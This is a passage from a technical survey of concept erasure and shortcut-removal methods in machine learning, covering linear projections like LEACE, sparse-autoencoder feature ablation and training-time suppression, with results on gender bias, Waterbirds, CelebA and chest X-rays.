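If the last layer is frozen, its weights don't adjust to the new range. This is usually the case in language models, where the layers after the projection are fitted to activations like those they were trained on.

### Results on biographies and language models

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of the Bias in Bios biographies, with occupation as the prediction task. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the root-mean-square gender gap across occupations fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. The gap can rise because linear guardedness equalises the average score for men and women overall, not within each occupation, where the gap is measured.

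Holstege and colleagues found that SPLICE improved on earlier projections when occupation and gender were strongly related. On the full set of 28 occupations, however, the projections performed similarly after refitting, as the theorem predicts. SPLICE is therefore hard to justify for a classifier that will be retrained without a penalty.

They also tested SPLICE on Llama language models with the output layer frozen. The aim was to remove gender stereotypes about occupations while keeping factual information about gender, such as that a waitress is a woman. A projection that deletes gender altogether would damage both. SPLICE preserved the factual information better than projections that ignore it. It also outperformed them on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can work out which of two people, identified by their occupations, a pronoun refers to.

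The harm from a badly chosen range is easier to see in an experiment by Belrose and colleagues, who removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted each projection to activations that the earlier projections had already changed. For LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal projection with the same kernel. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. A researcher using only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

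However, an oblique projection can lengthen vectors (see the SPLICE row of the table). In some models, repeated LEACE projections made the activations grow without limit. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance. The mixture still guards the concept because both projections delete the same directions.

### Why hiding the concept costs task accuracy

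The loss in the two-feature example does not come from a poor choice of projection. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that some such conflict is unavoidable whenever the task label and the concept are correlated. Consider a linear score $s$ for the task whose average depends on the bird but not on the background once the bird is known. The score's average still differs between backgrounds, because each background comes with a different mix of birds:

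$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid z=1] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid z=-1] = \beta\left(\mathbb{E}[s \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid y=-1]\right),$$

where $\beta = P(y=1 \mid z=1) - P(y=1 \mid z=-1)$. Linear guardedness requires the left side to be zero. If $\beta$ isn't zero, the score can't distinguish the birds on average.

Any useful linear score on a guarded representation must therefore contain a term that counteracts the background. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.8 and the average of $r$ would differ by 2 between the two birds. It would then differ by 1.6 between backgrounds, so the score needs the term $-0.8z$ to cancel that difference. This explains an odd result in the JSE experiments on Waterbirds, where the classifier used with LEACE did much worse on landbirds on land than on landbirds on water.

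He and colleagues measured the loss from projecting out a concept on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections), where 0.5 is chance. In the last row, the classifier is given the diagnosis and distinguishes images with a tube from those without among patients with the same diagnosis.

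| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Before LEACE, the linear classifier was better at detecting a pneumothorax in images with a tube than in images without one. After LEACE, it was worse. Performance fell most on the majority examples, as in the two-feature case. SPLICE did not help, and its results were within 0.009 of those for LEACE once He and colleagues retrained the linear classifiers.

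Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes the covariance with the concept within each task class instead of over the whole dataset. In the two-feature example, the bird is constant within a class, so only $x_2$ covaries with the background. The kernel is then $(0, 1)$, and the projection keeps the bird coordinate. Computing the covariance on group-balanced data would give the same direction. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the loss in the linear classifier's AUROC and left tubes no easier to detect within a diagnosis.

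This seems the better target for someone trying to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious feature. Even if a classifier recognises birds perfectly, the background can be guessed from its predictions 90% of the time because the two occur together, and this does not make the predictions worse. Removing the background from the whole representation makes sense when the aim is to keep it secret, but this only prevents linear classifiers from recovering it.

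TC-LEACE needs both labels and enough examples in every group. In the X-rays, it had to estimate one of its two directions from only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Its advantage also depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them only weakly related, the reduction in the loss that He and colleagues set out to test was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The reduction was concentrated in the most strongly related third of the pairs.

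### What linear guardedness leaves behind

A thresholded linear predictor can be more accurate than a constant guess, even when the constant guess is the best linear predictor under every convex loss. In the two-feature example, $r$ has no covariance with the background, but its sign matches the background in 70% of majority examples and almost no minority ones, or 63% of examples overall. A convex loss penalizes the large errors on the minority heavily enough to cancel the benefit on the majority, whereas accuracy counts every error equally. A classifier with several thresholds can reach 71% accuracy by guessing the background opposite to the sign of $r$ when $r$ is beyond $\pm 1$, because about 85% of those values belong to minority examples.

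Real representations retain much more information about the erased concept. After LEACE on the CelebA pairs, new linear classifiers predicted the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Even the predictions of a linear classifier can reveal the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, with $z$ positive in two opposite quadrants and negative in the others. With suitable cluster sizes, no linear classifier can predict $z$. But a four-class linear classifier can predict the quadrant, which determines $z$. They prove that two-class predictions can't reveal the concept in this way, provided that classifiers that output only one of two fixed probabilities also can't predict the concept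 from the representation. LEACE doesn't guarantee that condition, and the remainder $r$ doesn't meet it.

A concept can also be nearly undetectable to a linear probe on the whole dataset but still detectable among examples with the same task label, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found. One common correction can make this worse. It subtracts each concept group's average from the examples in that group, which requires knowing $z$ for every example. In the two-feature case, it turns the bird coordinate into $y - 0.8z$ plus noise, so a coordinate that held only the bird now also contains the background. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that this correction raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting chest tubes within a diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with before any erasure.

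### Erasure in document embeddings

The conflict disappears if the concept has little to do with the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case with document embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. People use distances between these vectors to search for related documents or sort them by topic. But documents from the same source or in the same language tend to have nearby vectors whatever they are about.

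The researchers used LEACE to erase the source or the language from the embeddings of ten models. In one test, they took summaries of Swiss court decisions and searched for each one's counterpart in another language. With the multilingual model E5-large, the nearest document was the right one in 17.5% of German–Italian searches before erasure and 82.6% after. For French and Italian, which the model already placed closer together, the figure rose from 83.1% to 98.3%. A small model, MiniLM, improved only from 0.3% to 2.3% on German and Italian; erasing the language can't make a model match content across languages if it never learned to.

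Erasing the source also improved clustering. Fan and colleagues grouped congressional bill summaries and newspaper articles into 21 clusters and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. MiniLM's purity rose from 0.346 to 0.507.

Erasure helped most where the unwanted feature dominated the embedding. In the German–French data, the direction with the most variance separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across the search tasks, the share of variance along the top direction correlated with the percentage improvement at 0.79. Deleting top principal components instead gave less consistent gains and badly damaged performance on other benchmarks.

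Fan and colleagues checked whether LEACE did similar damage by fitting projections to one collection and applying them to unrelated tasks. They tested two models, each with one projection fitted to bills and newspapers and another to two sources of US Supreme Court summaries. Average performance on legal and news retrieval did not fall, and scores on eight tests of sentence similarity stayed about the same or rose slightly.

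This is some evidence against general damage, but each projection removes only one direction from an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, and nothing suggests that the unrelated tasks depended on that direction. The test also provides little evidence about what happens to correlated features. In the court data, the same decisions exist in each language and the researchers dropped one version of a pair at random, so language carried almost no information about content. If the German summaries had mostly concerned tax and the French ones immigration, erasing the language would have removed part of the topic too. Fan and colleagues assume in their derivation that content and source are uncorrelated, and they note that the projection may distort content when the two are correlated.

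Erasure did not always help. Removing information about the news outlet from English articles did not improve results, because the data came from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing language information with LEACE gave mixed results for multilingual search. They suggest that erasure may help less with matching short queries to long documents than with matching documents to each other.

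## Removing features that a person can inspect

If every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, gender and occupation have the same covariance with the representation, so LEACE can't delete one without the other. There are also no minority examples to upweight and no balanced data to train a new last layer on. But a person who could read the directions in the representation might still recognise which ones concern gender. In SpuFix, people inspected principal components for this purpose. However, principal components must be perpendicular, and there can't be more of them than the representation has dimensions.

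### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites a representation $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$f_j = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot h + b_j), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$ of length one and an activation $f_j$, which the weights $w_j$ and $b_j$ determine. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

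The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most activations to zero. An SAE might have 65,000 features for a representation with 2,304 coordinates, but only 20 to 200 of them are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). People work out what a feature means by reading the passages where it is most active.

Ablating a feature means subtracting its contribution $f_j d_j$ from the representation. This can do less damage than projecting out a direction. In the drawing of birds and backgrounds, projecting out the tilted background direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ shortened the pure bird vector $(1, 0)$ by a fifth. If an SAE has learned both directions and the background feature has zero activation on that vector, ablating the feature leaves the vector unchanged.

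Researchers train the SAE without labels, usually on general text, in which many women are not nurses. This training encourages the SAE to represent gender and nursing separately, even if the classifier's training data don't separate them.

### Judging features by hand

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to correct a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset. They call the method SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

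1. Train a linear classifier for occupation on the representations of a language model, here the small model Pythia-70M.
2. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's loss on the training data, and keep those with the largest effects. This gave 67 features from various parts of the model.
3. Have a person inspect each feature, using the passages where it is most active and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant to occupation, including one that promotes female-associated words in biographies of women.
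4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, refit the classifier on the same training data with those features still at zero.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender, which should be about 50%.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
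| 55 features ablated by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features ablated using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons ablated using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Refitting helps even though gender still predicts occupation perfectly in the training data. Setting the gender features to zero leaves the classifier with only the remaining features, which are mostly about occupation.

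Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing those that contributed most to predicting gender on balanced data. However, Marks and colleagues had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for, so the task would be harder for someone inspecting a classifier with an unknown problem. The researchers could not inspect individual neurons instead, because they could make sense of almost none of them.

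### How much depends on individual words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task is too easy a test of the method. Ten of the 55 ablated features come from the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model has combined it with its context. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, while ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

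Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies also worked. A classifier trained on the edited text using the model's layer 1 reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in its worst group, about the same as SHIFT with refitting, and needed no SAE. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was only 86.5%. Deleting words also requires knowing that gender is the problem.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern. An SAE on the embeddings alone raised accuracy from 59% to 86%, and adding SAEs throughout the model raised it only to 88%. SHIFT's success on these biographies is therefore weak evidence that it can remove a spurious feature that no particular words reveal.

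### The spurious correlation removal score

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a test of SAE quality. The spurious correlation removal score is

$$S = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{before}}},$$

where $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracies on balanced data before and after ablation, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict the intended label without the spurious correlation. In the table above, ablation by human judgement scores $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$. The score uses average accuracy, so it can hide a weak group. The same ablation closed only 76% of the gap in worst-group accuracy.

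To automate step 3, Karvonen and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how closely each feature was related to gender and to each occupation. After they adjusted the instructions, its agreement with human labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also tried a version without a language model, which ablates the features that contribute most to a probe for the spurious label. Scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.81.

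On Pythia-70M, the best SAE raised accuracy from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the classifiers relied mainly on occupation even though gender predicted the training labels equally well. The researchers therefore removed occupation instead, which raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% for the first pair and from 69% to 94% for the second. The score measures how well an SAE separates two concepts, whether or not the removed concept is an unwanted bias.

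*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to over 200 SAEs of seven designs, usually ablating 20 features. It chose these features with a probe trained on the spurious label, such as gender. This method takes few resources, and the earlier correlation suggests that it ranks SAEs reasonably well. But the task is easier than SHIFT's, because someone without gender labels would first have to notice that the features concern gender and that gender is irrelevant.

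Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, scored best on Gemma-2-2B at the usual sparsity levels. Most other designs scored worse as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. A likely reason is that a larger SAE splits a broad feature into many narrow ones, so ablating 20 features no longer covers the whole concept.

Another problem is feature absorption. The sparsity penalty discourages activating both a general feature and a specific one that implies it, so the general feature can stay inactive when the specific one is active. For example, a feature for words starting with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of those words, which other features represent instead. A gender feature with similar gaps could look convincing to someone reading the passages that activate it most, but ablating it would leave gender information in place for some biographies.

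Changing how an SAE is trained can raise the score. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires $w_j \cdot d_j = 1$ for every feature, so that adding one unit of an active feature's direction to the input raises that feature's activation by one. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to zero for many features, and those features tend to be hard to interpret. With 65,000 features, the constraint improved the score on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, it helped only when more than about 110 features were active per token, and ordinary training was slightly better below that.

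### Features that the autoencoder lacks

Ablating an SAE's features can't remove information that the SAE failed to capture. For this score, Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the ablation to avoid disturbing anything else, so any information about gender in that error stays in the representation.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested how much this matters by keeping only an eighth of the features in the SAEs for Pythia-70M. On the data about professors and nurses, worst-group accuracy after ablation was 48.6%, compared with 76.0% with the full SAEs. Refitting raised it only to 57.1%, and the predictions still matched gender 68.8% of the time. Refitting on data in which gender predicts the label is safe only if the ablation has removed nearly all the gender information.

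They also finetuned the full SAEs on text similar to five example biographies, which raised worst-group accuracy to 88.5% before refitting. After refitting, the advantage over the general-purpose SAEs was only half a point (89.5% against 89.0%). The gain before refitting may be partly due to how they chose features. They used gender labels and tuned the number of features to ablate, while their figures for the general-purpose SAEs are the same as those Marks and colleagues got using human judgement.

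### Ablating features in an image model

The gains have been smaller on images. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with a caption for each class. For Waterbirds, they ablated the features whose average activation on images with the spurious attribute exceeded their average on other images by more than some threshold. For CelebA, they reversed the usual task and predicted gender, with blond hair as the spurious attribute.

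They chose the threshold in two ways. The strict threshold had to improve both overall and worst-group accuracy on validation data. The relaxed threshold prioritized worst-group accuracy and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. The table shows the best results across layers and SAEs.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 22.4% | 77.8% |
| Strict threshold | 24.6% | 81.1% |
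| Relaxed threshold | 36.6% | 86.7% |

Under the strict threshold, ablating random SAE features or CLIP's own neurons had almost no effect, so the choice of features matters. But the CelebA gain is small. The accuracies correspond to 140 and 146 correct answers out of 180, and the gain is the largest from many combinations of layer and SAE.

The larger gains required accepting possible losses in other groups. One reason may be that the selection rule also chooses core features. Because birds and backgrounds are correlated in Waterbirds, a feature that responds only to waterbirds would also have a higher average activation on water backgrounds, so the rule could ablate it. Comparing activations within each type of bird should avoid this, as TC-LEACE does for projections.

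### Whether another autoencoder gives the same result

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values learn different features, so a feature that a person labels "gender" and removes may be specific to one SAE rather than belong to the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether ablations carry over from one SAE to another.

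Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired the features of every two SAEs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. For each pair, Li ablated one feature, then separately its match, and compared the resulting changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the model's output:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

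where the sums run over a set of test images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first.

| Setting | Active features per token | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many SAE features | 76 | 70% | 58% |

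These rates are far above chance, since none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained features. But in the first setting, most ablations had a different effect when Li repeated them with another SAE.

Similar directions are not enough, because two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the error is

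$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.67, well above the limit. This error is cheap to compute, and it predicted the outcome of the full test correctly for about 99% of pairs.

Splitting does not explain most of the failures. When Li replaced the match with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE, the number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 in the first setting.

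The test is limited as evidence about SHIFT because Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images and sampled features at random, while SHIFT removes dozens of features that a person has recognised. Recognised features may be more stable than randomly sampled ones, and removing a whole set could have the same overall effect even if the individual features differ.

Still, the instability is a problem for SHIFT because the method is most useful when no minority examples exist, and without them a developer can't measure whether an ablation has worked. The developer could partly check by repeating the procedure with several SAEs and seeing whether the corrected classifiers agree on new, unlabelled examples. But the classifiers could also agree because all the SAEs had missed the same part of the spurious feature.

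## Suppressing easily learned features during training

DFR, SHIFT and the projection methods edit a trained network, so they can only work with the features it has learned. For example, a new last layer did poorly on the cars and trucks in Dominoes when the top digit had always matched the label in training. The alternative is to remove the easy feature during training, so that the network has to learn another one to lower its loss. When Shah and colleagues deleted the linear feature from their synthetic data, the same networks learned the slabs. They knew which feature to delete, but the methods below have to identify it, so they rely on simplicity bias and suppress whatever the network learns most easily.

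### Erasing shortcuts from the input

The lens network in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) was designed for training without human labels. In one such task, a program rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and a network has to predict the angle. The task is meant to make the network recognise objects in order to tell which way up they are, but it can also work out the angle from a watermark.

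The lens $L$ is a small network that takes an image and outputs a slightly altered one. The main network $F$ trains on the altered images in the usual way, while the lens minimises

$$-\ell(F(L(x)), y) + \lambda\, \lVert x - L(x) \rVert^2.$$

The first term trains the lens to make the task harder, and the second keeps the image close to the original. A watermark is a good target because it covers few pixels and the main network relies heavily on it.

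To test this, Minderer and colleagues added a small arrow to CIFAR-10 images so that its direction revealed the rotation. They froze the main network and fitted a linear classifier to identify the ten kinds of object. Its accuracy was 17.8% without the lens and 76.8% with it, compared with 81.8% when the images had no arrow. The gains were smaller on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the lens raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points across four training tasks. The lens did not raise ImageNet accuracy for SimCLR, a stronger method.

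Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens to ordinary supervised training. They split it into two networks. One outputs an attention map $A$, with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and the other outputs a replacement image $R$. The classifier receives

$$I' = A \cdot R + (1 - A) \cdot I,$$

where $I$ is the original image. The penalty on the lens is $\max(\rho, \bar A) - \rho$, where $\bar A$ is the average of the attention map. With $\rho = 2.5\%$, the lens can replace about 25 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image for free.

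Training a lens against a classifier can make the two oscillate. Once the lens had removed a shortcut, the classifier stopped using it. Removing the shortcut then no longer helped the lens, so the lens stopped, which presumably let the classifier pick the shortcut up again. Müller and colleagues reduced these oscillations by also training the classifier on the original images, where the shortcut is always useful, so that the lens always benefits from erasing it.

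The table gives accuracy on test images without shortcuts.

| Training images | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no shortcut | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans, no shortcut | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

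With this remedy, the classifier still learns the shortcut from the original images. These tests use clean images, so they don't measure whether a misleading dot would still fool it.

The lens also needs a suitable value of $\rho$. In the dot-position test, the best value was about the share of the image that the dot covered, and much larger values made the lens damage the rest of the image. Müller and colleagues found this value using clean images. They had no clean images for a set of chest X-rays, so their only evidence there was heat maps showing that the classifier's focus moved from text in the corners towards the lungs. They leave backgrounds and other large shortcuts to future work, so the method is not suited to Waterbirds.

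### The feature sieve

The feature sieve, from *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, works inside the network, so the shortcut doesn't have to be small. It assumes that a network computes simple features in its early layers and these crowd out complex features in later layers. An auxiliary classifier takes the representation at an intermediate layer as input, and training alternates between two steps.

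1. **Identify.** Train the main network on the labels as usual. Train the auxiliary classifier on the same labels, but don't let its gradients reach the main network. It then has to use features that are already there.
2. **Erase.** After a set number of batches, freeze the auxiliary classifier and update only the layers below it, to minimise the forgetting loss

$$L_f = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} \log q_c(x),$$

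where $q_c(x)$ is the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to class $c$ out of $n$.

The forgetting loss is lowest when every class has probability $1/n$. With two classes, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 1.52, and an even split gives 0.69. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the loss penalises any confident prediction, right or wrong.

*Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2024) gives some evidence for looking at early layers. Classifiers attached there made more errors on examples with spurious features, and were more confident in those errors than in others. But the right layer varies, and Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing layer-specific fixes separately for each dataset and architecture. In the sieve, the position and size of the auxiliary classifier are settings to tune.

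A uniform output from the auxiliary classifier does not prove that the feature is gone, because the lower layers could move it to a direction that the frozen classifier doesn't use. The next identification step retrains the auxiliary classifier, which can then find the feature in its new direction.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show that a network can retain a feature that no longer shows in its output. They trained a small autoencoder to hide one feature of its input. With the encoder frozen, the output's AUROC for detecting the feature fell to 0.505, about chance, but restoring a single bias raised it to 0.815. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors could still detect traces of the feature. The sieve also changes the encoder,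 but the evidence that it erases features comes from linear probes, which would miss such traces.

Erasing the easy feature also doesn't guarantee that the network learns the hard one. One test used the paired digits and photographs, with settings tuned on images in which the digits were random. With the photographs randomised at test time, the sieve's accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 100% for ERM, so the network no longer relied on the digits. But with the digits randomised instead, the sieve reached only 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for ERM and the 95.4% that Shah and colleagues had got from a network trained on the photographs alone. The sieve did much better on coloured digits, reaching 99.5% when the colours were random, compared with 57.0% for ERM.

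The next table gives the published benchmark results. BAR (Biased Activity Recognition) shows six actions against typical backgrounds in training, such as climbing on rocks, and unusual ones at test, such as climbing on ice. Its training set has no minority examples, so JTT and SPARE have nothing to upweight. NICO tests models on animals in settings absent from the training data, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ImageNet models misclassified.

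| Test | ERM | Best earlier method | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on images like the training data | 35.3% | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| BAR, tuned on images like the test data | 51.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| CelebA, examples against the correlation | 52.5% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| NICO | 75.9% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.0% |

The sieve's clearest gain over earlier methods is on ImageNet-A. Its leads on CelebA and in the first row for BAR are smaller than the variation between runs, and on NICO a method that searches over network architectures did better. The sieve's training does not use group labels, but on CelebA the researchers chose its settings by validation accuracy averaged over the groups, which requires group labels for the validation set.

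### Shrinking the neurons behind confident predictions

Alignment-Gated Suppression (AGS), from Dwivedi, Kalagond and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Internal Alignment Flows for Robust Learning Under Spurious Correlations*, acts on the last layer's weights while the whole network trains. For an input $x$ of class $k$, the contribution of neuron $j$ is

$$e_{jk}(x) = -\,p_k(x)\, W_{jk}\, h_j(x),$$

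where $h_j(x)$ is the neuron's activation, $W_{jk}$ is its weight for class $k$, and $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. More negative values mean stronger support. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 has a contribution of −0.95 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, and −0.10 if the probability is 0.10. Confidently classified examples therefore dominate the average, and in Waterbirds most of those belong to the majority groups.

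At each training step, AGS does the following:

1. Average $e_{jk}$ over the examples of class $k$ in the batch, and update a running average $\tilde E_{jk}$ that gives the new value a weight of 0.25 and the old average 0.75.
2. After five epochs of warm-up, flag the 20% of neurons with the most negative $\tilde E_{jk}$ in each class.
3. Multiply every last-layer weight by $(1 - \alpha s_{jk})(1 - 0.05\alpha)$, where $s_{jk}$ is 1 for flagged neurons and 0 for the others. Then make the ordinary training update.

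With $\alpha = 0.075$, the value used for Waterbirds, each step shrinks a flagged weight by about 8% and the others by about 0.4%. Ten steps in a row would leave a flagged weight at 44% of its original value if the training updates didn't also change it.

Dwivedi and colleagues report these accuracies. EvA is an earlier method that deletes suspicious channels after training and then refits the last layer.

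| Method | BAR | CelebA, examples against the correlation | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.5% | 52.5% | 63.7% |
| JTT | 68.5% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Feature sieve | 72.1% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| EvA | 73.7% | 88.7% | 81.3% |
| AGS | 76.1% | 94.0% | 80.9% |

AGS adds less than 5% to training time. It did best on BAR, but on Waterbirds it was no better than EvA, so suppressing neurons during training had no clear advantage there over deleting them afterwards. Like most methods that train without group labels, AGS used worst-group accuracy on a validation set to select models.

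The CelebA comparison is doubtful. Its ERM figures are identical to those in the feature sieve paper, which used a smaller network and predicted hair colour. Dwivedi and colleagues say they predict gender, with hair colour as the spurious feature. If the baselines come from the hair-colour task, AGS's lead of more than five points may be due to the difference in task.

AGS may not reduce reliance on backgrounds at all. In another experiment, on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, it raised accuracy from 80.2% to 82.5% on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. But accuracy rose more, from 91.1% to 94.3%, on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class. The gap between the two, which measures how much the network depends on the background, grew from 10.9 to 11.8 points.

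This could happen because the formula doesn't distinguish core neurons from spurious ones. Suppose one neuron is active for every waterbird and another for every water background, with equal activations and weights. Suppose also that the network gives every waterbird a probability of 0.9. The bird neuron supports the class in all waterbird images and the water neuron in only 95% of them, so the bird neuron has the more negative average and AGS would flag it first. If the water neuron has twice the weight, as in the two-dimensional drawing, AGS would flag the water neuron first. So AGS flags the background when the network already relies on it more than on the bird. It also flags 20% of the neurons in every class even if the data contain no spurious feature.

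Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that AGS can shrink core features. They plot the contributions of "spurious" and "robust" neurons, but they define a neuron as spurious if AGS flags it often. Since AGS flags the neurons with the most negative contributions, the two groups' contributions would differ whatever the neurons represent.

Suppressing individual neurons also assumes that different neurons encode core and spurious features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found this separation in a small network trained on coloured digits. New last layers trained with an $\ell_1$ penalty used three of the network's 32 neurons to predict the digit and a different neuron to predict the colour. But Le and colleagues found neurons in a larger network that responded to both skin lesions and patches, and shrinking such a neuron weakens both features.

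A related method, *SFP* by Wang, Guo and colleagues, prunes the network during training. It treats examples with unusually low loss as dominated by spurious features and penalises the activations they produce, which raised average accuracy over seven datasets from 70.6% to 72.8%.

### When the easy feature is the right one

All of these methods could erase a core feature that is easy to learn. Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, this risk depends on the share of majority examples. When 95% of examples are in the majority, the spurious feature has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature for the network to learn it faster. At 60%, it has to be five times as strong, so the network may well learn the core feature first.

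In one experiment by Marty and colleagues, digit shape was easier to learn than the watermarks that revealed an image's source, so simplicity bias kept the network from relying on the watermarks until it had enough data to learn them. A method that erased the easier feature would have pushed the network towards the watermarks.

The lens has the same problem. When Minderer and colleagues allowed it to make only small changes to images in the rotation task, it altered dogs' eyes and noses first. These features show which way up a dog is, but they also help to recognise one. The researchers therefore train the main network on both altered and original images where memory allows, then join the representations of the two versions so that a later classifier can use either. This makes sense when the later task is unknown, but it also lets the classifier rely on the shortcut if the shortcut predicts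 the labels in the new training data.

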